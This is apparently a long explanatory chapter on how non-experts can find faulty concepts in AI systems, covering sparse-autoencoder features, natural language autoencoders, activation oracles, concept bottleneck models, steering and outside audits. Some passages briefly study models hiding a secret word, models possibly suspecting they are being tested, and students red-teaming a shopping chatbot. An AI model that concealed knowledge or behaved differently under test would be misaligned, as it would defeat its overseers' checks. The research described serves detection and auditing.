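| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are general-purpose models, trained on very large collections without a fixed list of categories. All four were harder to read than ViT-B, the older kind of model, which is about the same size. How well a model performed on other tasks didn't predict how readable it was, although six models are too few to rule out a connection.

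People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating those features and agreed on them least. A user who feels she understands a feature therefore needs to test that understanding on new photographs.

Such testing is expensive at scale. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. At the same price per feature, testing the roughly 400,000 features in ConceptViz, which come from a small model, would cost about $1.5 million.

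### A correct name for an unused feature

Suppose one feature of the flood-plain classifier responds to grazing cattle. The hydrologist names it correctly and can predict which new photographs will activate it. She still doesn't know whether the feature makes the classifier more likely to label a photograph a flood plain, makes it less likely, or has no effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about images in general, that a coherent set of examples may not establish that a feature influences the model's behaviour.

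Some classifiers are built so that people can look up how each concept affects the result. Their score for each category is a weighted sum of concept strengths, much like the robot arm's reward. If cattle have a strength of 0.9 and a weight of −0.5, they lower the score for "flood plain" by 0.45. In one of De Santis and colleagues' examples, a picture of a turtle wrongly activated the concept for trucks, but that concept had a negative weight for "turtle" and so lowered its score. A reader who saw only the list of active concepts could easily have assumed that trucks raised the score.

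Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' classifier also breaks its scores down this way. When it mistook a basketball picture for volleyball, the breakdown showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had raised the scores for both sports. To check that the contributions were real, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, starting with the largest. The scores fell faster than when they ranked concepts by other common measures of importance. The classifier lost less than three percentage points of accuracy compared with the network they built it from. This breakdown depends on the classifier's design, though, and a sparse autoencoder attached to an ordinary model doesn't provide it.

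A name can also fit a feature only because the thing it names usually occurs with something else, as cattle do with wet grass. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests for this with artificial images in which only one property changes. The hydrologist could run a similar test by editing the cattle out of a photograph and leaving the grass. In the study, autoencoders with very many features sometimes did worse on this test, so splitting activations more finely doesn't always give people better concepts.

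Asking people to predict the output comes closer to testing whether they understand how the model uses its features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), online workers saw pictures of the patterns behind a model's decision and chose the image that best matched them. Their success in predicting the model's output rose by nearly 30% when its final layer used only a few features. They could do this even when the right image came from a different category, so they weren't just recognising the category. In everyday use, people may predict the output correctly without understanding the model. A hydrologist can predict most of a good classifier's answers by looking at the land herself, so she learns more from predicting its mistakes. The most direct check is to change a feature and watch the output, which is also a way to correct a model.

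### A tool for people who already know the field

ConceptViz combines several of these checks. A user types in a concept, and the program suggests layers and features that might match it. She can then read the passages that activate a feature, try her own sentences, and strengthen or weaken the feature to see how the model's text changes.

Li and colleagues tested the program with 12 computer science students. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", and then explored a subject of their choice. Their average ratings for the program's parts, workflow and ease of use were all between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. The published results don't include how many students found a suitable feature, and there was no other tool for comparison.

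All 12 participants had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders, so the study provides no evidence about non-experts. Even so, one participant said that choosing a layer well required knowing how different layers capture meaning, and another wanted an overview of the model's architecture. Someone without this background, such as a hydrologist, would need at least as much help.

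### Descriptions in plain language

Other tools are meant to make this background unnecessary. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in plain English. The hydrologist could give it the activations from a survey report and ask whether the text concerns land that floods.

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to inspect. The first learns to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. They train together to reduce the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, and score the result as

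share explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations).

The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the text is true. The text could identify an activation without explaining it, as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar tool by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training had worked, and simple classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories.

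Some statements in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that statements repeated at several nearby words were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined. The researchers could check only statements about the text the model was reading, and the same method can't check a statement that the model suspects it is being tested.

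*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using facts that the researchers know and the model doesn't normally state. In one test, the model reads English essays by native speakers of nine languages, and the researchers check whether the descriptions mention the writer's native language.

An imperfect description can still help people find a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Long before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native speaker of that language. This led Anthropic's researchers to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

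The people who read those descriptions were specialists. Other AI models did most of the grading in the published evaluations, and in one check two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand. There seems to be no published test of whether lay people can use such descriptions to find a wrong concept. Lay people would find the descriptions easier to read than a list of activations, but that could make the false details more convincing. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about a 2002 awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner. A tool might describe it fluently but with the wrong host or date, and a reader who hadn't seen the sentence would have no reason to doubt the description.

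*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a concept can be present in a model's activations without an activation oracle mentioning it, so an answer of "no" doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept.

Users also can't rely on the confidence an oracle reports. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) had four oracles try to recover a secret word that training had hidden in a model, and the oracles' confidence figures were useless. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better. Having the oracle score each possible answer worked better still, when the user could list the answers in advance. A hydrologist who wants to know whether a model has learned the geologist's sense of "flood plain" or the planner's could write out both definitions and compare their scores. Ideally,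 she would first try the method on a few models for which she already knows the answer.

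## Correcting concepts inside a trained model

Suppose the hydrologist discovers that her flood-plain classifier gives a field a higher score when cattle are grazing in it. She wants it to ignore the cattle, but an ordinary network may have no single number for "cattle" that she could change. A concept bottleneck model has one for every concept on its list. It first predicts concepts that people have named, then decides only from those predictions:

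c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the input (such as a photograph), c is the list of concept scores (usually between 0 and 1), and y is the decision. The first step, g, is a neural network. The second step, f, can be as simple as a weighted sum.

### One case or every case

Imagine a program that judges photographs of skin lesions from two concepts, "ulcer" and "scale" (flaky skin):

P(malignant) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = 2.0 × ulcer − 1.0 × scale − 0.8

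A photograph scores 0.9 for "ulcer" and 0.2 for "scale", so s = 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. A doctor looks at the lesion and sees that the supposed ulcer is a smear of ointment. She sets "ulcer" to 0, which makes s = −1.0 and the probability 0.27. This corrects only one case, and the program may make the same mistake if the next patient has used the same ointment.

She could also remove "ulcer" for all cases by setting its weight to zero. The probability for this photograph would again be 0.27, but no lesion could score above 0.31, the result when "scale" is 0. If the program classifies lesions as malignant at 0.5 or more, it would classify every lesion as harmless, because the other weights and the −0.8 were suitable only with "ulcer" included.

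### Corrections from someone who is always right

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that these models could compete with ordinary networks on accuracy. One graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, and was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. It got 20% to 24% of the photographs wrong, depending on how the researchers trained it, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

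Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the predicted scores with the correct values. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. A program, not a radiologist, made these corrections by looking up the right values. The bird experiment also assumed that experts never misjudge a feature and that all birds of a species look alike. These results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what people would achieve than to a forecast.

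*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an even more generous test on models that describe each picture in words before classifying it. Adding one concept to the description raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the models most often got wrong. But the program chose that concept by looking up the correct class, which someone trying to identify a flower would not know.

Even perfect corrections can fail if training puts too little emphasis on the concepts. Engineers often train both steps together to minimise

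error in the decision + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. When Koh and colleagues made λ very small for the x-rays, supplying the correct concept values made the grades slightly worse.

### Scores that carry hidden information

This can happen because of leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond what the concept's name describes. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so rulers in the training photographs help predict cancer. The skin program has no concept for rulers, but it can encode that information in its score for "ulcer". For a lesion without an ulcer, it might give a score of 0.4 if there is a ruler in the picture and 0 if there isn't.

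Both scores are below 0.5, so a doctor would read both as "no ulcer", and a test of the program's concepts would mark both as correct. If "scale" is 0, the photograph with the ruler gets a probability of 50% and the one without gets 31%. A doctor who changes 0.4 to 0 to make the absence of an ulcer definite lowers the probability by 19 points, because she has unknowingly removed the information about the ruler.

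Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a collection that contained neither digit. The true answer was always no, so the concepts could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the two scores, got odd or even right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores also reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the first network without reference to odd and even, so leakage can occur even when the two networks are trained separately.

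*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't capture. If the score for tumour grade also encodes that information, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade.

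### Detecting and reducing leakage

One test for leakage is to replace every score with its true value and see whether the decisions get worse. Parisini and colleagues did this with two models that classified pictures of simple shapes. Both got every concept and every decision right. After the replacement, one still got every decision right, but the other lost 67 points of accuracy. All the scores had already been on the correct side of 0.5, so the replacement had only rounded them to 0 or 1. A fall in accuracy like this shows leakage, but a model can pass the test and still leak.

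Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure leakage directly. For each concept they calculate

leakage = max(0, (I(score, decision) − I(true value, decision)) / H(decision)).

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H is the total uncertainty about the correct decision. The result is 0 if the score carries no more information about the decision than the true concept does. In the digit experiment, the true values carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even, but 69% accuracy means the two scores together removed at least 11% of the uncertainty. A second measure does the same for the information one concept's score carries about another concept.

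Low leakage is not always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one type of model because the model predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Correcting those concepts would be unlikely to help.

Designers can reduce leakage by training the concept step separately and rounding its scores to yes or no before the decision. Raising λ also helps up to a point. But neither method adds information that the concept list lacks. To check whether the list is missing something, Parisini and colleagues suggest training the decision step on the true concept values alone. On one skin-lesion dataset, accuracy was 99.9% with all 18 concepts and fell to 84% after the researchers removed eight. An engineer can run this check, but deciding which concept to add requires knowledge of the subject.

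*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, a model without leakage identified 48% of the birds, while a model with 500 extra, unnamed numbers beside its concepts identified 73%. The second model also responded well to corrections, because it was penalised during training for wrong decisions made after the true concept values were filled in. This training teaches the model to use corrected values while keeping the extra information elsewhere.

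This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. It helps less when a doctor has to explain a decision, because she can see the 22 concepts but not what the other 500 numbers contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage couldn't fully explain the decision either, and would be wrong more often. That seems right for identifying birds, but for cancer treatment, Parisini and colleagues would rather conclude that the available concepts are not enough. A hydrologist who needs a rule that a landowner can challenge has the same reason to insist on a complete list.

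### When people make the corrections

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* tested whether people could get the gains that Koh and colleagues had simulated. In the lay study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first without help, and in the other 14 a program suggested a move based on the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted how often people chose the best move according to a strategy guide.

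Four of the eight groups used a program that was right about 99% of the time in testing, and the other four used one that was right 81% of the time because it had learned from a deck with different-looking aces and sevens. In each set of four, one group saw only the suggested move, another also saw the concept scores, and a third could change the scores with sliders and watch the suggestion update. The fourth had sliders and a heat map of the parts of the picture that mattered.

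| Group | Best moves, accurate program | Best moves, inaccurate program |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggestion and concept scores | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, but never used them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concept scores improved people's moves (p = 0.042). Using the sliders made no significant difference overall, although the results with the inaccurate program are encouraging. Only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them, so the last row covers few people, and they may already have been more careful players. With the accurate program, every group would have done better by copying its suggestions.

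The expert study had 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All had concept scores and sliders, and half also had heat maps. The program was right about seven of the ten photographs. The seven participants who used the sliders got 78.6% right, and the five who didn't got 78.0%.

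The experts' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but mostly did not improve the program's diagnoses. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the program relied on different concepts from the ones people chose to correct. Leakage could produce the same pattern. Designers of such tools could show which concepts most influence the decision, so that doctors don't spend time correcting scores that make no difference to it.

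The study measured trust by how often people agreed with the program. The experts agreed with its first diagnosis in 66% of cases where they used the sliders and 82% of cases where they didn't. Since the program was right 70% of the time, the researchers suggest that using the sliders brought trust closer to the right level. But the experts may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. The 66% figure also doesn't show whether they agreed in the cases where the program was right.

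The blackjack players showed the opposite pattern, agreeing with the program on 87% of moves where they used the sliders and 77% of other moves. A move counted as agreement if it matched any suggestion the program made, before or after a change, so moving the sliders gave players extra chances to agree. The researchers' concern about too much trust is still reasonable, because a player who adjusts the scores until the program suggests the move she wanted could easily take its answer as independent support.

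### Why deleting a concept is not enough

Correcting single cases is a poor way to fix a mistake that a model keeps making. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) lets users mark concepts as spurious, meaning they predict the answer in the training data for the wrong reason. In its main example, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appeared in front of water, so the model had learned to use concepts such as "beach" and "lake".

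Deleting those concepts can fail because other concepts carry some of the same information, or because the model relied so heavily on the deleted ones that it works poorly without them, as happened when "ulcer" was deleted from the skin program. Ordinary retraining doesn't solve the problem, because water still predicts waterbirds in the training pictures. After users removed the background concepts from one model, retraining made "water" and "bamboo" important instead.

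Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the marks to change the training data. The model first scores every training picture for the marked concepts. The program then makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the bird labels, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. It estimates the probability η that each combination of background and label came from the shuffled copy, and gives the picture the weight

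u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose there are 100 pictures, divided as follows:

| Picture | Original data | Shuffled copy, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45 | 25 | 0.56 |
| Waterbird on land | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Landbird on land | 45 | 25 | 0.56 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Each waterbird on land now counts nine times as much as a waterbird on water, and the background no longer helps to predict the bird. Because a few pictures with large weights can make training unstable, the program also alters some of the common pictures. For example, it might blend bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on a lake and keep the label "waterbird". Then it retrains the model.

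Six people marked concepts in two kinds of model, one that showed its concepts as patches of training images and one that showed them as words. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. The second task was to tell cats from dogs, where the misleading clue was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

| Model and task | Original | Concepts deleted | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
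|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug did best in all four comparisons here, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Its 51.9% for birds has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions, and a version that changed only the weights did slightly better, at 55.6%.

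The study provides less evidence about who can do the marking. All six users were computer science graduate students. Their instructions explained the problem with an example about wolves and snow, and the researchers had deliberately included some suspicious words in the list of concepts. Two users who marked the same model agreed well about patches (98% for birds and 82% for cats and dogs) but poorly about words (51% and 45%).

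GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, also marked the concepts in the word-based models. Retraining with its marks gave 58.3% for birds and 87.5% for cats and dogs, about the same as with the students' marks. Anyone who knows what a bird is can see that "beach" is not part of one. Expertise should matter more when the clue is plausible. Only someone who knows the valley could tell whether the cattle in the hydrologist's photographs are there by coincidence or because farmers graze land that is too wet to plough.

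### Turning features up and down

Most large language models have no bottleneck of named concepts. People can instead change the labelled features that researchers find in a model's activations. To "steer" a model, a program adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activations h while the model reads and writes:

new h = h + k × v

A positive k turns the feature up and a negative k turns it down. Claude's preoccupation with the Golden Gate Bridge came from this kind of change.

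A feature's label can be a poor guide to what happens when the feature is turned up or down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements that the model is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Someone who wanted more disclaimers would presumably turn the feature up. But at a moderate setting, the model began to replace disclaimers with philosophical musings, and at a high setting the disclaimers disappeared completely. In a small Gemma model, turning a similar feature down made the model speak as "we".

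*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) helps explain such surprises. It distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that push the output towards that concept, and finds that the first kind is relatively ineffective for steering. A hydrologist who chose a feature because it activates on reports about flood plains could therefore have chosen one that does little to steer the output.

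Steering can also damage unrelated abilities. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down three features of the Qwen model, with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Turning down any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they turned down all three, the model wrote placeholders where the ingredients and tools should have been. A strict automatic check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the activations equally far in random directions. So the damage came from these features, not just from the size of the change.

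Standard checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, detected no problems even at settings where the variety of the model's vocabulary had fallen to a third of normal. These experiments used models far smaller than today's best, which may be more robust. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Durmus and colleagues, who found that steering works within a limited range and has unintended effects, and Wu and colleagues, who found that simpler methods did better than steering with such features.

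Little evidence exists about how well non-experts can steer a model. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) describes an exploratory study in which people personalised a chatbot built on a Gemma model. In one version, they moved a slider between −100 and 100, and the change took effect immediately. In another, they first chose between sample answers so the program could work out a suitable setting. A third had no such control and learned from what they typed. The chatbot's answers tended to match people's preferences.

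Preferences are easy to steer because users can read an answer and see whether they like it. The slider's designers had also chosen the direction and limited it to a range that worked. Someone correcting a concept has to choose the feature themselves, and may never see the harm the change does to other answers. For example, a person who turns down a feature to stop a chatbot from philosophising is unlikely to ask it about tyres in the same conversation, so they wouldn't notice if those answers got worse.

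The hydrologist should probably try rewriting her prompt first. If she does steer the model, she should write down 20 or so questions beforehand, some about flood plains and some about unrelated topics, and compare the model's answers before and after each change. She should read the answers herself, because an automatic check could pass a bad one, such as a recipe with no ingredients.

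## Finding faulty categories from a system's outputs

Most people who suspect that a system has a faulty concept can't inspect or adjust its features. If the woman with the political video channel relies on a filter that the platform runs, she can see only which comments it hides, but she can still audit it from outside.

Suppose a viewer complains that the filter hides harmless comments that mention a disability. The owner gathers 200 comments, some hidden and some not. Without looking at the filter's decisions, she sorts them by whether they are harassing and whether they mention a disability. She judges 100 of them harmless. The filter hid 12 of the 40 harmless comments that mention a disability (30%) and 6 of the 60 that don't (10%). She reports both rates to the platform, with the comments attached.

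Each step can miss something. Without the complaint, she would probably never have tested comments about disability. If she had gathered only hidden comments, she would have seen none of the abuse the filter let through. Sorting by a single property could miss a fault that affects only deaf viewers who swear. The comparison could mislead her if comments about disability also tend to be angrier, because the filter might be reacting to the anger. If her report gives only the number of mistakes, the platform won't know what they have in common.

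To deal with the problem of anger, she can change one thing at a time, for instance by posting "As a deaf man, I loved this" and "As a tall man, I loved this". *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar audit by Wilson and Caliskan, who put names associated with different ethnicities and genders on identical CVs and had a program rank them for a job. Such pairs give good evidence of what causes a difference, but only for properties the auditor thinks to test.

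### Where suspicions come from

Ordinary users often think of properties that specialists don't. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how 17 people without technical training audited Perspective API. Each auditor first rated about 20 comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". A tool called IndieLabel used these ratings, and those of the people who had labelled Perspective's training data, to predict how the auditor would rate a much larger collection of comments. The auditor then chose a topic, and a chart showed where Perspective's ratings differed from the predictions. An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

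The auditors in Lam and colleagues' study found that Perspective missed veiled hate, and that it also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too many comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault. Predicting how an auditor would label comments saves a lot of labelling, but some apparent disagreements between the auditor and Perspective will be wrong predictions. These errors are probably most common for people whose views were rare among the original labellers, so those people have the most reason to read the examples before reporting them.

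Personal experience also helps people find faults in generated images. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Mack and colleagues in which 25 people with disabilities reviewed generated pictures and found stereotypes that existing lists of harms did not cover, such as showing disabled people as sad, lonely and mostly wheelchair users. Hobbies can help too. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), one young auditor spent much of her time checking what an AI system got wrong about types of shark.

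Some platforms help users pool their findings. On WeAudit, a 2025 platform for auditing image generators, users explore and inspect images, reflect on them and report problems, and other users discuss and verify the reports. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a field study of several weeks, WeAudit users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and practitioners considered the reports useful enough to act on. People also pool findings without a special platform. Shen and colleagues describe how communities harmed by a system gather online to propose explanations and look for bias together.

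*MonitrLLM* (2026) collects a community's real conversations with language models, along with what each user wanted and whether they thought they got it. This can catch faults that nobody would have thought to test for, but only those that arise in the ways the community already uses the models.

### How many outputs to look at

Without a suspicion to follow, the channel owner could read a random sample of the filter's decisions. If 2% of them show a particular fault, the chance that 50 random decisions include none of it is

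0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance of seeing none in 50 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

If a non-expert checks 50 decisions and sees no sign of a fault, she can be fairly confident only that the fault affects less than about 6% of the system's decisions. Seeing one example may not alert her, because it could look like an accident. If she needs three examples to suspect a pattern and the fault affects 2% of decisions, she has only an 8% chance of seeing that many in a sample of 50.

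This is a good reason to pool findings. If ten people each read 50 different decisions, they should see about ten cases between them. But around seven of the ten will have seen one case or none, and may not think it worth mentioning unless somebody asks.

People can also fail to notice a fault in results they are looking at. Rezk and colleagues held three workshops in which 21 adults audited a search engine for Wikipedia. Participants first saw a simple keyword program give poor results for "famous doctor", then saw a neural network do much better. In the last task, they used the neural network to search for the painkiller Tylenol. The researchers had added a few words to a biography that normally ranked 17th, which lifted it into the top five, and showed participants only those five results.

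Participants initially accepted the results as genuine and became suspicious of the biography only after the facilitators had asked them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think the network's earlier success had made people less critical. That seems likely, but everyone who did the Tylenol task had done the earlier ones, so we can't tell how much of their uncritical response came from trust and how much from the unfamiliar task. As with the floodgate reviews, planting a few known mistakes in the sample would guard against both.

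### Looking where the fault is likely

A directed search finds rare faults much faster than random sampling. Suppose 200 of the filter's 10,000 decisions are wrong. Only 400 of the comments mention a disability, but the filter got 120 of those wrong. If the owner reads 50 of those 400, she should find about 15 mistakes, compared with about one in a random sample of 50 from all the comments.

She can't conclude that the filter is wrong 30% of the time. That rate applies only to comments that mention a disability. For the overall rate, she has to weight each group by its size:

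0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 0.83% ≈ 2%.

The error rate among the other 9,600 comments is 0.83%, but she would need a separate random sample of them to estimate it. If she sampled only 50, she would have a 66% chance of seeing no mistakes, and might then put the overall rate at 1.2%, which is too low. It makes sense to use the directed search to find what goes wrong and a large random sample to estimate how often.

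Park and colleagues' experiment illustrates how much the search method affects the apparent failure rate. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never tested an AI system in this way, to look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student spent 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI programs that suggested messages to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. The average share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% alone to 14.2% with the programs. The chatbot was the same both times, and neither figure measures how often an ordinary shopper would meet a failure.

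The programs helped some people much more than others. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help and six had a lower one, while the other 35 found no failures either way. Help also led the average student to try more kinds of approach (3.3 instead of 2.5), although the students as a group had already covered every kind without it. Suggestions were most useful to people who had no ideas of their own, but they could also narrow what someone tried next. A community of auditors should therefore probably collect its members' suspicions before showing them any suggestions.

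### Sorting with Vipera

Images can differ in more ways than most people would think to check. Huang and colleagues built a tool called Vipera to help people check more of them. A user enters a prompt such as "a cinematic photo of a doctor" and gets a set of images, along with a tree diagram of some of the things in them. She can add a criterion to the tree, such as the doctor's gender. A language model then labels every image by that criterion, and a bar chart shows the totals.

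The tool also suggests new criteria by pointing out differences between two images. It suggests new prompts too, such as one with "nurse" in place of "doctor", and applies the existing criteria to the resulting images so the user can compare the two groups.

Twenty students and four expert auditors used Vipera to look for faults in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Each had three 15-minute sessions on one topic, such as a family picnic. Everyone started with a version that had criteria and bar charts but no tree or suggestions. Half then got the tree and the other half got the suggestions, and everyone finished with both.

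People used more criteria with either kind of guidance than without, and the most with the full tool. The suggestions also led them to try more prompts and look at more images. But they saved fewer images and charts as evidence, 0.8 per prompt with the full tool compared with 1.2 with the plain version. Huang and colleagues think people were concentrating on exploring. People may instead have already saved the obvious evidence in earlier sessions, since the plain version always came first. Guidance broadened the search, but the study doesn't show that people found more real faults.

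Participants rated their performance higher with the full tool than with the plain one (p = 0.040 after correction for multiple comparisons). The test was one-sided, so it counted only improvements as evidence. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the result is weaker than it looks. The drop in mental effort when people had only the suggestions is more convincing (p = 0.002) and would remain significant on a two-sided test.

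Students and experts did not differ significantly in how they combined their sources of ideas, which included the tree, the suggestions and personal experience, but with only four experts, the study could easily have missed a difference. The students also weren't complete beginners, as participants rated their familiarity with AI auditing at about 3 out of 5 on average. One expert relied mainly on looking at the images. He said if he had started with a version that offered suggestions, he would probably have depended on them and missed what he noticed in the images.

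The labels were a more serious problem. Many participants noticed that the language model had mislabelled images, but only about half of those tried to correct it, and many ended up trusting wrong results. An auditor interviewed before the study had estimated that such labels are right about 90% of the time. If that applies equally to men and women, and 10% of the doctors in the images are women, the bar chart will show

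0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%,

almost twice the true share. A user who checked 30 or so labels by hand would have a good chance of discovering that the labeller was unreliable.

### Judging one answer by similar cases

An auditor who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell whether an individual answer is wrong. Showing her training examples from the category the system chose can help. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested which examples work best, again using handwritten Kannada numerals.

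The usual method picks the examples that most resemble the new image. This can disguise a mistake. If the program takes a 6 for a 7, the method looks for the 7s most like that 6, and the error seems reasonable. Ford and Keane's method picks typical 7s instead. It builds a prototype P by taking the middle value of each pixel across all the 7s in the training data, and then scores every candidate example N by

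distance = Σ ‖M × (N − P)‖²,

where each M is a mask that keeps only a region of the image that matters for recognising a 7. The program shows the three candidates with the smallest distances. The new image does not appear in this formula, so unless the program narrows the candidates first, it will show the same three examples for every image it classifies as a 7.

Ford and Keane recruited 98 people online and showed each person 36 classified numerals, half of them misclassified. Each numeral came with three examples, chosen by the usual method for one group and by the new method for the other.

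| | Most similar examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong classifications (1 to 5, higher means more correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of classifications judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Average time per numeral | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more suspicious of wrong answers without making them doubt right ones. But the gain was modest, and the average rating of 2.49 was still near the middle of the scale. People found the two kinds of example about equally helpful and trusted the system equally with either. The test used clean, centred images, and half of the answers were wrong. Someone checking a system that is wrong 2% of the time might pay less attention.

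The channel owner could use this method if the platform agreed to show three typical "harassing" comments beside each comment it hid. If all three were threats and the hidden comment was a joke, she would have reason to suspect that the system had misclassified the joke. She would have reason to suspect that the concept itself was faulty if all three merely contained swear words. She can't produce these examples herself because they come from the platform's training data.

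### Reports that developers can use

A list of failures is hard to act on without a record of the attempts that found nothing. Park and colleagues showed the students' reports to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online retailers. The practitioners wanted to know what the students had covered, how they had produced each failure, and whether the same messages would still cause it after a repair. They also wanted to check the AI programs that had helped with the audit. This is sensible because the students often accepted those programs' verdicts and draft reports with little change.

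The channel owner should therefore report all 200 comments, how she chose them and what she decided about each. She may not be able to tell the developers what caused an error. Participants in the search workshops kept asking whether a bad result came from the collection of articles or from the ranking program, and they could not tell from the results alone. Similarly, seeing that a comment is hidden does not show her whether the cause was the classifier, its threshold or a separate list of banned words.

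### Two concepts that agree on every case

Even if the filter agrees with the owner on all 200 comments in a later audit, it may not be using her concept of harassment. If every harassing comment in her sample was also rude, a filter that hides rude comments aimed at a person would have made the same decisions. That filter would let through the repeated polite requests for a date that her definition covers.

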